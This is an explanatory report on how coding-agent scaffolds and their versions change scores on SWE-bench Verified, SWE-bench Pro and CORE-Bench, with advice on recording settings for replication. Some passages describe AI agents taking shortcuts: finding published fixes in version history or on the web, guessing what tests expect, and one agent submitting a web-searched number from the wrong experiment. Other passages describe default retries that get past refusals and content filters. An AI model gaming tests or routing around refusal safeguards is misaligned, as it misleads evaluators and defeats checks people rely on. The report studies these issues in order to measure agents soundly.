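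Codex CLI runs into a bigger problem with this rule. With most current GPT models, Codex has the model write a short JavaScript program that calls the MCP tools, rather than offering the model each tool separately. Inspect therefore receives calls that match nothing the model directly requested, and it denies all of them. To avoid this, the researcher has to set require_proposal=False for each bridged server. A researcher who forgot the setting might conclude that GPT models in Codex are bad at using the database, when Inspect had blocked every query.

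### The Inspect SWE package and its versions

Few researchers need to write the bridge code themselves, because Meridian Labs publishes Inspect SWE, a package that wraps outside coding agents so they work like any other Inspect solver. The command below runs the earlier set of puzzles with Claude Code as the scaffold.

```
inspect eval inspect_evals/gdm_intercode_ctf --model openai/gpt-6-luna --solver inspect_swe/claude_code
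```

According to Meridian Labs (2026), the package gained Codex CLI in September 2025, Gemini CLI and mini-SWE-agent in February 2026, and OpenCode in May. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* includes runs of Claude Code and Codex through the package, with an extra tool for checking token usage. METR modified the package's agents for its own tests.

Meridian Labs' *Claude Code* lists the options for claude_code(). The researcher can add text to the system prompt, remove tools, allow several scored attempts and choose separate models for the roles that Claude Code normally gives to Opus, Sonnet, Haiku and subagents. These roles all default to the model under test. A "centaur" mode lets a human participant use Claude Code, so a study can measure people working with a model. The list doesn't include forward_generation_config, so a researcher who wants Claude Code's own temperature and effort settings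 may have to call the bridge directly.

The version option sets which copy of the agent runs. The choices for Codex, described in Meridian Labs' *Codex CLI*, differ slightly from those for Claude Code.

| Version setting | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| "auto" (default) | The copy in the sandbox, or else the current stable version | The copy in the sandbox, or else the latest version |
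| "sandbox" | Only the copy in the sandbox | Only the copy in the sandbox |
| "stable" | The current stable version | Not available |
| "latest" | The newest version | The newest version |
| A version number | Exactly that version | Exactly that version |

Under "auto", two researchers with identical code can run different agents. One may have an old copy of Claude Code in the container image, while the other's evaluation downloads the current stable version. A single researcher can also get different versions if half of a study runs in March and the rest in April. The documentation for an R package that runs the same agents, tidyverse's *agent solvers*, recommends a specific version number for reproducibility. This seems right for any comparison between models. A study of what users currently get could reasonably use the newest version, as long as it records the version.

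Pinning the agent's version doesn't pin the version of the wrapper around it. Meridian Labs' *inspect-swe 0.3.2* (2026) lists about 70 releases of the package between August 30, 2025 and November 19, 2026. Version 0.3.2 requires Inspect 0.3.291 or later, so anyone who installs it for a new feature also gets the bridge's newer defaults.

Several of these releases changed how an agent behaves. In September 2025, Meridian Labs made the system prompt written for GPT-5-Codex the default for Codex. In December, it switched the default to the GPT-5.1 prompt, which adds guidance on using Codex's planning tool. A model tested in Codex in November and again in January may therefore have received different instructions, even if the researcher had pinned the Codex version. The options table in Meridian Labs' Codex documentation still lists gpt-5-codex as the default profile, contrary to the changelog.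 Researchers can avoid the uncertainty by setting the model_config option, which selects the prompt, and checking the system prompt in the log.

Meridian Labs has also held agents at older versions when the newest one didn't work with the bridge. On October 7, 2025, it pinned Codex to version 0.44.0 because later versions included a file-editing tool that Inspect couldn't yet support. Nine days later, it returned to the latest version, which included the new tool. On January 31, 2026, it set "auto" to select Claude Code 2.1.3, to avoid a bug in how other versions compacted long conversations when their model calls went through a gateway. Until Meridian Labs restored the normal behavior on February 10, "auto" could give an evaluation an older Claude Code than ordinary users had, though probably one that worked better through the bridge.

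A change on March 18, 2026 affects scores more directly. Since then, claude_code() has by default retried up to three times when the model refuses a request or Claude Code crashes. The documentation also lists a retry option for refusals in Codex, but the researcher has to set the number of retries, as with react().

The difference matters most in tests of hacking or biology. If a content filter had a 40% chance of blocking a certain request on each attempt, an agent without retries would fail on it 40% of the time, while one with three retries would fail less than 3% of the time (0.4⁴), provided the attempts were independent. Researchers who ran Claude Code and Codex with the package's defaults could easily mistake this gap in failure rates for a difference in skill.

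Retrying crashes is easier to defend when the aim is to compare models, since a crash of the program is weak evidence about the model. A buyer might prefer to count crashes as failures, because the product would crash for the buyer too.

### How often coding agents change

Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, counted the releases of five open-source coding agents between March 2025 and February 2026. They left out Claude Code because its source code isn't public. For comparison, they included two established developer tools, the code editor VS Code and GitHub's command-line tool.

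| Program | Releases in the period | Releases per week |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 716 | 18.0 |
| Codex | 518 | 12.4 |
| Gemini CLI | 330 | 10.3 |
| Qwen Code | 288 | 10.0 |
| OpenHands CLI | 19 | 1.5 |
| VS Code | 40 | 0.8 |
| GitHub CLI | 33 | 0.6 |

These figures probably overstate how often an ordinary user's agent changes. The count for Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, seems to include test versions and nightly builds. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found 43 stable releases, about one and a half a week. The paper doesn't give a similar breakdown for Codex. Even at one and a half releases a week, an evaluation that downloads the newest version for each batch of runs could use six or seven versions in a month.

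To measure how these releases affect an agent's performance, the researchers then ran 35 consecutive stable releases of Qwen Code with one fixed model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct. They hosted the model on their own server so that no provider could change it during the study. Each release tried 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified twice, with a ten-minute limit per problem, for a total of 3,500 runs.

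The share of problems solved didn't improve significantly over the 35 releases, and some early releases did better than later ones. The later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls, so a study with a fixed token budget might find a decline where one without a budget finds no change. The ten-minute limit may also have lowered the later releases' scores, if their extra steps took extra time.

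With only 50 problems and two runs of each, chance can easily move a release's score by several points. The result is decent evidence against a large upward trend, but it doesn't show that any two neighboring releases perform equally well. It also covers only one agent and one fairly small model, and a stronger model might make better use of features that Alibaba added later.

In the paper, releases with more new features tended to solve more problems (a correlation of 0.44) and use more tokens. Changes to the code that communicates with the model, and to the code that manages its context, most often coincided with worse results. These are correlations across 35 releases, so they are suggestive at best, but it makes sense that changes to what the model reads would carry the most risk. The compaction bug that led Meridian Labs to hold back Claude Code was a fault of this kind.

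Ben Sghaier and colleagues say that users tend to blame the model when an agent gets worse after an update. The example session in their paper includes a notice that Qwen Code had updated automatically. They advise researchers to report the scaffold's version as well as the model's, and to measure tokens and tool calls along with the share of problems solved.

### What a replicator needs to know

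*ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of real AI research problems, compared Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.5 with Codex running GPT-5.2-Codex. The paper argues that comparisons between scaffolds are meaningful only under identical conditions, such as the same web access, budgets and prompts, and reports considerable effort to find neutral ones. Anyone repeating a comparison through a bridge needs a written record of those conditions and of the software that applied them.

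| Setting to record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the outside agent | "auto" and "latest" select different versions over time |
| Versions of Inspect and Inspect SWE, or of EvalScope | The bridge's defaults and the agent's default prompt can change between releases |
| Container image | It may contain its own copy of the agent |
| Model under test, and the models used for background calls and subagents | Aliases can bring other models into the score |
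| Temperature, token limit and reasoning effort that reached the model | Inspect drops the agent's own values by default |
| Web search, code execution, network access and forwarded headers | The bridge and the Inspect SWE agents have different defaults |
| Additions to the system prompt, and the model_config option for Codex | Both change the model's instructions |
| Bridged tools, other MCP servers and disallowed tools | They change what the agent can do, and Codex may need require_proposal=False |
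| Scored attempts, and retries after refusals and crashes | Claude Code gets three retries by default, and Codex needs an explicit number for refusals |
| Limits on time, tokens and messages | Versions of the same agent can differ widely in how many tokens they use |

Recording a setting as "default" leaves later readers to find out what the default was on the day of the run. Publishing the full log helps, since it contains the system prompt, the tools the agent offered and the model names it requested. Researchers should also keep a copy of the agent program, because Inspect SWE's cache holds only the five most recently downloaded versions and the vendor may not offer old ones forever.

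## SWE-bench Verified under one common scaffold

A researcher who runs outside agents has many settings to record. An evaluator who mainly wants to compare models can have fewer to record by running all of them in one simple scaffold. Epoch AI does this with SWE-bench Verified, and its records show how the method works and what its limits are.

### The benchmark and its faults

Each of the 500 tasks comes from an issue (usually a bug report) that developers of one of twelve open-source Python projects fixed. The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) explains that, to solve a task, the model must make the tests that failed because of the bug pass without breaking the tests that passed before. The annotators who checked the benchmark thought an experienced engineer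 could finish about 90% of the tasks in under an hour. Nearly half of the tasks come from the web framework Django.

Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Brand and Denain had estimated that 5% to 10% of its tasks were invalid, but a later audit by OpenAI, which helped create the benchmark, suggests that at least 16% are, or about 82 tasks. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also warns that the tasks have increasingly leaked into training data and recommends a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

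By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had nevertheless scored 97% in testing by Vals AI, a benchmarking company. It failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed most of the 82 with faulty tests. Models that pass such tasks have probably either seen the published fixes in training or become good at guessing what the tests expect.

A patch that passes the tests may also be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked maintainers of three of the projects to review patches from Epoch AI's runs. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. When a scaffold raises the score, the increase may therefore overstate the improvement in code quality.

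### mini-SWE-agent and the bash-only leaderboard

The benchmark's main leaderboard accepts any system, including ones that write several fixes and pick the best. SWE-bench's maintainers added a bash-only leaderboard because they originally wanted to compare language models. Every model on it runs in mini-SWE-agent, a plain ReAct loop whose only tool is a bash shell, so the model has to search, read and edit files with ordinary Linux commands. The SWE-bench site now shows the bash-only results by default for the Verified tasks.

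Like Inspect's bash tool, mini-swe-agent runs each command in a fresh shell. According to the package page for *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, the saved record of a run is identical to the messages sent to the model, so anyone investigating a failure can read exactly what the model received.

The maintainers make general fixes, clarify the prompt and publish the configuration, but they don't tune the setup to raise scores. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed a new round of these results because they didn't come from the laboratories that built the models. Vals AI also uses mini-SWE-agent, though it concedes that someone might build a better scaffold for a given model. The practice has spread to newer benchmarks. All the current results for DeepSWE, a set of newly written coding tasks that Epoch AI tracks, come from mini-SWE-agent.

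Even this small scaffold has changed in ways that could affect scores. Version 1 extracted commands from the model's ordinary text, whereas version 2 uses structured tool calls. Version 1 also set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, and version 2 leaves it unset. SWE-bench's maintainers warn that results from the two versions are not necessarily comparable. A model trained heavily on tool calls could score higher in version 2 without being any better at fixing bugs.

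### Epoch AI's own loop

Epoch AI's scaffold is slightly more elaborate. Its prompt is close to the bash-only one and gives the model the issue, the repository, the available tools and the token budget. It also includes an instruction not to modify the tests. If a model renames a function and updates the tests to match, its code may work, but the task counts as a failure because the grader uses the project's own tests, which still call the function by its old name.

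The rest of the scaffold is a ReAct loop, with a reminder after each step of how many tokens the model has left. The model may use up to two million tokens of new input and output, plus 20 million cached tokens, which the provider has already processed in an earlier call. The cached allowance is so large because the scaffold resends the whole conversation at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the hundredth call contains about 200,000, and the first hundred calls total roughly ten million.

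Epoch AI checks the limits after each turn, and a model that has exceeded one must submit its work as it stands. Models have reached the limits only when something has gone badly wrong, such as when they get stuck in a loop. The limits therefore don't hinder most models, although the reminders could still lead a cautious model to finish early.

The scaffold provides a bash tool and two tools for editing files. Inspect's text_editor follows Anthropic's design. The apply_patch tool follows OpenAI's and takes a block of text listing the lines to remove and add. Epoch AI offers both because they belong to the two leading programming interfaces for coding models, and other developers often adopt them. Both also have public specifications and have changed little over several generations of models.

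Epoch AI's earlier scaffold shows why familiar tools matter. In 2025 it used tools from SWE-agent, an academic scaffold with its own file viewer and editor. Brand and Denain found that some models often failed tasks because they couldn't call these tools correctly. DeepSeek's R1-0528 solved 33% of the tasks in this setup, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with Agentless, a scaffold that leads the model through fixed steps instead of letting it choose its own. Other differences between the two evaluations may explain some of the gap, but a common scaffold can clearly put one model at a severe disadvantage.

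Offering both editors is a sensible compromise, but it isn't neutral. Claude and GPT models each get an editor that resembles their developer's own, while a model from another company may have been trained on neither and have to rely on bash. mini-SWE-agent avoids this by giving no model a special editor, but it favors models that are better at using shell commands. Epoch AI's tools also differ slightly between models, since OpenAI models newer than GPT-5.1 get OpenAI's native versions of the patch and shell tools.

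The tasks run in a bare Linux container without network access. Epoch AI also deletes the part of the project's version history that postdates the issue, because it contains the developers' fix. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), links to records of agents in shell-based scaffolds finding fixes in the version history or on the internet.

Epoch AI excludes 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its machines, which leaves 484. The exclusions seem to matter very little. On the bash-only leaderboard, they would lower GPT-5 mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

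### Why the version matters

On February 12, 2026, Epoch AI replaced its scaffold, and scores rose significantly. Its log records four releases in less than a month.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 | February 12 | New scaffold, environments and token limits |
| 2.0.1 | February 13 | Newer version of Inspect |
| 2.0.2 | February 13 | Claude Code and Codex added, native tools for newer OpenAI models, a fix to token counts for Google models |
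| 2.0.3 | March 6 | A safeguard to stop Epoch AI's tools from overriding those of Codex |

Because of the upgrade, a score from January 2026 isn't comparable with one from March, so Epoch AI reran key models and left older results out of its default chart. Models it didn't rerun have no score comparable with the new ones.

Adding a fixed correction to the old scores wouldn't make them comparable with the new ones, because a model that had kept failing to call the old tools had more to gain from the upgrade than one that had used them without trouble. Epoch AI changed the scaffold, the environments and the token limits together, so the rise in scores doesn't measure the effect of the scaffold alone.

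Epoch AI doesn't expect the three later releases to affect existing scores. It gives a good reason for version 2.0.2, whose changes didn't apply to any model it had already tested. The claim is harder to judge for version 2.0.1, because new versions of Inspect sometimes change what a model receives. Rerunning one or two models would be an easy way to check.

### The same models in Claude Code and Codex

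Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15, which is a reason to use a common scaffold. When it varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions that needs no tools, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, those differences weren't statistically significant.

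Epoch AI considers the scaffold the setup choice that most affects agent benchmark results, especially for weaker models. However, the 11- and 15-point differences are the largest found between scaffolds for each model, and they do not show whether the same scaffold was best for both. The two models could have ranked in the same order under every scaffold.

Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models, but says that assessing frontier capabilities requires leading products such as Claude Code. Vals AI tested two models in both kinds of scaffold, and its results do not fit the second claim very well.

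| Model | Scaffold | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mini-SWE-agent | 88.6% | $1.92 | 9 min 27 s |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 85.8% | $0.67 | 2 min 15 s |
| GPT-5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% | $1.36 | 7 min 6 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 76.4% | $0.65 | 1 min 49 s |

Both models solved more tasks in the minimal scaffold than in their developers' products. The standard error of such a difference is about two points if the runs are independent, so chance could explain the 2.8-point gap for Opus 4.8 but is less likely to explain the 6.2-point gap for GPT-5.5.

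The products took about a quarter of the time and cost less than half as much, so they may have run with less reasoning effort. Vals AI's description of its method covers only mini-SWE-agent, so it doesn't give the products' reasoning effort. A company that fixes thousands of small bugs might well prefer the cheaper and faster product. But the product may not produce the highest score a model can reach, which some safety evaluations need.

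The choice of scaffold also changes the gap between the two models. Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by 6.0 points in mini-SWE-agent and by 9.4 points when each runs in its native scaffold.

### SWE-bench Pro gives the opposite result

CAIS tests models on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, which cover several programming languages. Its common scaffold, Terminus-2, works only through a command line. To check this setup, CAIS also ran three OpenAI models in Codex CLI at their highest reasoning setting and compared the results with OpenAI's own.

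| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex CLI | OpenAI's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

Here the native scaffold did better with every model, and the smaller models gained most. GPT-5.4 scores 13.1 points higher than its nano version in Terminus-2 but only 2.6 points higher in Codex. The 10.5-point difference between these gaps is nearly three times its standard error, assuming independent runs. A buyer who saw only the Terminus-2 scores could easily pay for the large model when the small one in Codex would do almost as well on these tasks.

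The common scaffold also reverses a comparison between companies. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in Terminus-2, 6.2 points ahead of GPT-5.4. In the developers' own reports, GPT-5.4 leads by 57.7% to 53.4%. The scaffold probably accounts for only part of this reversal, because GPT-5.4 still scored three points below OpenAI's figure when CAIS ran it in Codex.

Vals AI and CAIS used different models, tasks and command-line scaffolds, so their results don't contradict each other. Together, the results are good evidence against any general rule that native scaffolds raise or lower scores.

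Evaluators also disagree on which common scaffold to use. Scale Labs runs SWE-bench Pro in SWE-agent, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9%, according to Augment Code's *Auggie tops SWE-bench Pro*. CAIS got 51.4% for the same model in Terminus-2. Augment Code's own run of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code gave 49.8%, but that figure deserves some caution because Augment Code sells a competing agent, which came first in its test. Other differences in setup, such as the measures CAIS took to hide the published fixes, may explain part of the 5.5-point gap between the SWE-agent and Terminus-2 results.

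### What the public leaderboard adds

The comparisons so far involve only a few models. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran no models themselves but used the full SWE-bench leaderboard, where outside teams submit results from their own scaffolds. For each of the 134 submissions on SWE-bench Verified, they took the published list of solved tasks and tried to identify the model and scaffold behind it. They could use only the 61 submissions where a single model was clearly enough named. These covered 30 models and 34 scaffolds, but just 55 of the 1,020 possible pairs.

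Among models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scaffold was 15.6 points. The largest gap was 29.8 points, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had entries with nine scaffolds. By comparison, 8.8 points separate first place from thirtieth on the leaderboard.

Some of this variation has nothing to do with the choice of scaffold. The same model and scaffold appeared more than once in only five cases, where the median gap between repeat submissions was 5.4 points. The widest gap was for a scaffold from the software company EPAM, which solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks in three submissions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Submissions under the same scaffold name evidently don't always use the same software.

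To compare the influence of scaffolds and models, Liu and colleagues fitted a simple equation to the scores:

score = overall level + scaffold effect + model effect

The fitted effects span 37.6 points from the worst scaffold to the best, and 47.9 points from the worst model to the best. The leaderboard is therefore roughly consistent with Brand and Denain's claim that scaffolds matter as much as models, but this result is rather fragile. The equation fits the data almost perfectly (R² = 0.989), but it has 16 adjustable parameters for only 20 average scores, so a close fit was almost guaranteed. A range also depends on its two extremes, so a single very weak scaffold can widen it considerably.

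The equation assumes that a scaffold helps every model equally. Liu and colleagues tested this in nine sets of two models and two scaffolds, and found significant interactions in six. In one of the six, the ranking of Agentless and EPAM's scaffold reversed between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with an interaction of 15.1 points. But the EPAM score in that comparison is an average of the three submissions above, which differ by up to 23 points. The significance tests account for the choice of tasks but not for variation between runs, so they probably make the interactions look more certain than they are.

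Data of this kind can't establish how much a scaffold alone raises a score. Teams choose their model and scaffold together, and fitting one to the other may take months. Suppose a skilled team builds a scaffold around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a less experienced team tries the same model in an older scaffold for an afternoon. The difference between their scores reflects the scaffolds, the teams' skill and how long each team worked. Teams also choose which results to submit, and may leave out combinations that did badly.

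The leaderboard does support the narrower conclusion that a score reflects the model and scaffold together, not the model alone. Separating their effects requires a factorial design, such as the three-by-three grid on SWE-bench tasks described under "One model in several coding scaffolds". Liu and colleagues say such an experiment would be decisive, though it would also need repeated runs.

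## CORE-Bench and the switch to Claude Code

On the SWE-bench leaderboard, outside teams choose which models and scaffolds to combine. They have less control over this on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), because a team at Princeton University runs or reproduces every result itself. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 task attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000.

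### HAL's benchmarks and scaffolds

Before HAL, researchers had run four or more of these models in the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks. HAL lists the model and scaffold for every score, so readers can compare different models in the same scaffold or the same model in different scaffolds.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Scaffolds in the HAL paper |
|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web | Uses live websites | Browser-Use, SeeAct |
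| AssistantBench | Carries out multi-step web tasks | Browser-Use |
| GAIA | Answers questions that need web search and reasoning | Open Deep Research |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces results of published papers | CORE-Agent, generalist |
| ScienceAgentBench | Analyzes and plots data | Self-Debug |
| SciCode | Writes scientific algorithms | SciCode Tool Calling |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes bugs in Python projects | SWE-Agent, generalist |
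| USACO | Solves programming contest problems | Episodic + Semantic |
| TAU-bench Airline | Handles airline customers' requests | Generalist |

Most of these scaffolds come from earlier work and suit one kind of task. The HAL team built the generalist scaffold with smolagents, a Hugging Face library, and gave it the same prompts and tools on every benchmark. It usually did worse than the task-specific scaffolds. CORE-Agent beat it in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, and SWE-Agent beat it in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, but the generalist cost less in 20 of those 24 comparisons.

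A generalist scaffold can outperform a specialized one. On GAIA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 74.5% in the generalist scaffold and 30.9% in Open Deep Research, according to HAL's page *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025)*. On Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better in Browser-Use and OpenAI models did better in SeeAct, so the better scaffold depended on the model.

A scaffold can also raise scores unfairly, as when the one supplied with TAU-bench included test examples in its prompt. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they dropped the results from their analysis. HAL's page *GPT-5 Medium (August 2025)* still lists 52% for GPT-5 with that scaffold, compared with 30% with the generalist scaffold.

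### Reproducing a paper's results

In CORE-Bench Hard, the agent receives the code and data behind a published paper. It has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output, such as which group of patients has the highest median for a heart measurement. The 45 tasks come from computer science, social science and medicine, with code in Python and R.

The papers come from Code Ocean, which hosts research code in a form that others can run. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticizes this choice because it favors projects that are already reproducible. The benchmark's creators also left out code that took more than 45 minutes to run. A high score is therefore rather weak evidence of how well an agent would handle a typical paper's code.

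*CORE-Bench* (2024) introduced CORE-Agent, which adapted AutoGPT, an early general-purpose agent, to the benchmark's tasks. HAL's CORE-Agent uses smolagents instead, which makes it easy to swap models. Its prompts still give specific directions for reproducing papers.

### From 42% to 95%

In late November 2025, HAL published a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, below the 51% of the older Opus 4.1. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then sent the HAL team a scaffold that used Claude Code. The team spent three days checking his results and announced them on December 3 in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The same model scored 78% with the new scaffold under the same automatic grading.

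Carlini's scaffold had quite different effects on other Claude models. The scores below are from HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard and match the rounded figures in the announcement.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% | +17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% | +13.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 |

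Opus 4.1 is first of the four in CORE-Agent and last in Claude Code.

The comparison mixes runs with and without high reasoning effort. HAL's page *CORE-Agent* shows that the two Sonnet scores come from high-effort runs. Without high effort, Sonnet 4.5 scored 37.8% and Sonnet 4 scored 28.9%, so the switch may have helped them more than the table suggests. For Opus 4.1, the team used the run without high effort. The high-effort run scored 42.2%, the same as in Claude Code.

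Each score also comes from a single run on 45 tasks, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of about ten points if the runs are independent. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gain of Opus 4.5, but it could account for the loss of Opus 4.1 and perhaps for the gains of the Sonnet models. The changes for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.1 differ by 44 points, about three standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence of an interaction. (A statistical reanalysis of HAL's runs comes up under "How many scaffolds a model ranking needs".)

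Carlini had also found errors in the grading. To allow for small variations in results, the benchmark's creators had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval. With three runs, this interval extends about five standard deviations either side of the mean. But if all three runs gave the same number, the standard deviation was zero and the interval had no width, so an agent whose answer differed in the twelfth decimal place got no credit. Other questions were vague enough to have more than one valid answer.

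The team reviewed eight affected tasks by hand and graded Opus 4.5's answers to all of them as correct. It removed a ninth task because the paper's dataset was no longer online. The score rose from 78% to 95%, with two failures in the remaining 44 tasks. (Before the review, Opus 4.5 had 35 correct answers, and it ended with 42, so the review added seven on balance rather than eight.)

The switch of scaffold accounts for about 36 points of the 53-point rise from 42% to 95%, and the review accounts for about 18. However, the leaderboard shows a manually checked score only for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, so the 95% is not comparable with the 42%, which still reflects the faulty grading. CORE-Agent's score would have been about 61% if a review had also given it credit for eight more tasks, and about 43% if the review had given it no extra credit. The gap under corrected grading would therefore be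 between 34 and 52 points.

Nobody had noticed the errors earlier because the best agents scored around 20% when the benchmark was new. An agent that can't install the software never gets far enough for rounding to affect its score. Such grading errors lower the scores of the strongest model-scaffold pairs most, so they can hide part of a good scaffold's advantage.

### Two explanations for the jump

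The HAL team said it was unsure why Claude Code helped Opus 4.5 so much. It suggested that Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

Both would explain why Opus 4.5 gained and Opus 4.1 didn't, but they don't explain Sonnet 4 very well. It seems to have gained too, though it was the oldest of the four models and wasn't part of the 4.5 series. The announcement gives no direct evidence about how Anthropic trained any of these models.

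*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, June 2026) provides better evidence. It introduced a corrected benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1, after the team found errors in 15 of the original tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as an answer already in a supplied file. The new version keeps 29 of the old tasks, many with corrections, and adds ten. The team ran three models in CORE-Agent, in their native scaffolds and in OpenCode, which belongs to neither of the models' developers.

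| Model | CORE-Agent | Native scaffold | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 89.7% (Claude Code) | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% (Claude Code) | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 94.9% (Codex CLI) | 84.6% |

For Opus 4.5, the 36-point gap has shrunk to less than eight points, or three tasks. Corrected grading and the change of tasks probably explain some of the decrease. The time limits also favored CORE-Agent, which had five hours per task while the other scaffolds had 45 minutes. Five of Claude Code's seven failures were timeouts. In one, Opus 4.6 had already computed the right answer when time ran out. With equal limits, Claude Code might well have matched CORE-Agent on Opus 4.6 and increased its lead on Opus 4.5.

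Opus 4.6's perfect score in CORE-Agent is hard to reconcile with the second hypothesis. If the scaffold's instructions held back stronger models in general, they should have held back Opus 4.6 at least as much as Opus 4.5.

GPT-5.4 scored 44 points higher in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, than in CORE-Agent. It also scored 33 points higher in OpenCode than in CORE-Agent, although with more reasoning effort. Most of the 44-point gap therefore seems to come from something that went wrong in CORE-Agent rather than from a special fit with Codex, so the results are weaker support for the first hypothesis than that gap alone would be.

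All three models scored eight to ten points higher in their native scaffold than in OpenCode. This is modest evidence for a native advantage, and METR got a contrary result when it compared Claude Code and Codex with its own scaffolds. Even if the advantage is real, training may not be the cause, because Claude Code and Codex could simply be better software. Running GPT-5.4 in Claude Code and the Opus models in Codex, which the study didn't do, would help to tell these explanations apart. If Claude Code were just better software, GPT-5.4 should benefit from it too.

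A newer version of a native scaffold can also work less well with its developer's own model. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher in Codex 0.122 than in Codex 0.130.0, where it ran fewer commands and wrote a quarter as many tokens.

### What the logs show about CORE-Agent

Nadgir and colleagues used a language model to sort the logs of 390 runs by the agent's approach. In CORE-Agent, models often answered by looking at an image of a figure, even when the code had printed the number as text. Opus 4.5 did this in 62% of runs in CORE-Agent and 3% in Claude Code. GPT-5.4 did this in 56% of runs in CORE-Agent and 1% in Codex.

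Reading the figure worked 93% of the time when the paper's code had run properly, but only about half the time when the agent had given up on the code and looked at a figure as a last resort. Nadgir and colleagues attribute most of CORE-Agent's shortfall to these last-resort attempts.

Agents in CORE-Agent also fixed the original code directly less often, in 49% of cases compared with 82% in Codex. Direct fixes succeeded 95% of the time, and complete rewrites 68%. Agents may be more likely to rewrite code when a task is hard, which would exaggerate the difference in success rates, but a similar gap remained across the 26 tasks where some agents tried a direct fix and others tried a rewrite.

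Some failures came from setup faults. In one task, CORE-Agent's links to the data pointed to a folder from a different run, so the input folder was empty. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's results instead of repairing the links, and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. Opus 4.6 hit a similar problem in CORE-Agent, recreated the links and solved the task. Like the bridge faults in Inspect, these setup faults can be mistaken for a poor fit between model and scaffold.

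The evidence that models and scaffolds interact is stronger than the evidence for either explanation. The HAL team had assumed that the two were only loosely coupled, so one scaffold could work for all models. The Opus 4.5 result led the team to consider looking for scaffolds that suit particular models, and it called on AI companies to disclose the scaffold behind every score they publish. It also expected model developers to gain an advantage over independent scaffold developers, because only model developers can train a model to fit a scaffold. HAL has since stopped adding new models to its leaderboards to concentrate on measuring reliability.

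### The same gap for two models on SWE-bench Verified Mini

SWE-bench Verified Mini is a random sample of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. HAL's pages for the two models give these scores:

| Model | SWE-Agent | Generalist scaffold | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% | 34 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 46% | 12% | 34 |

Both models score 34 points lower in the generalist scaffold, and Sonnet 4.5 leads by 22 points in both scaffolds. The scaffold has a large effect on both scores but no visible interaction with the choice of model. Each result comes from a single run on 50 tasks, so an interaction of ten or even twenty points could easily go undetected.

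Other models don't fit this pattern as neatly. The *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard has two scores for OpenAI's o3, 46% and 0%, and two for o4-mini at low effort, 54% and 6%. The lower scores presumably come from the generalist scaffold. Since o3 can fix nearly half of the bugs, its score of 0% suggests that the setup failed altogether, perhaps because the model couldn't submit its changes in the required form.

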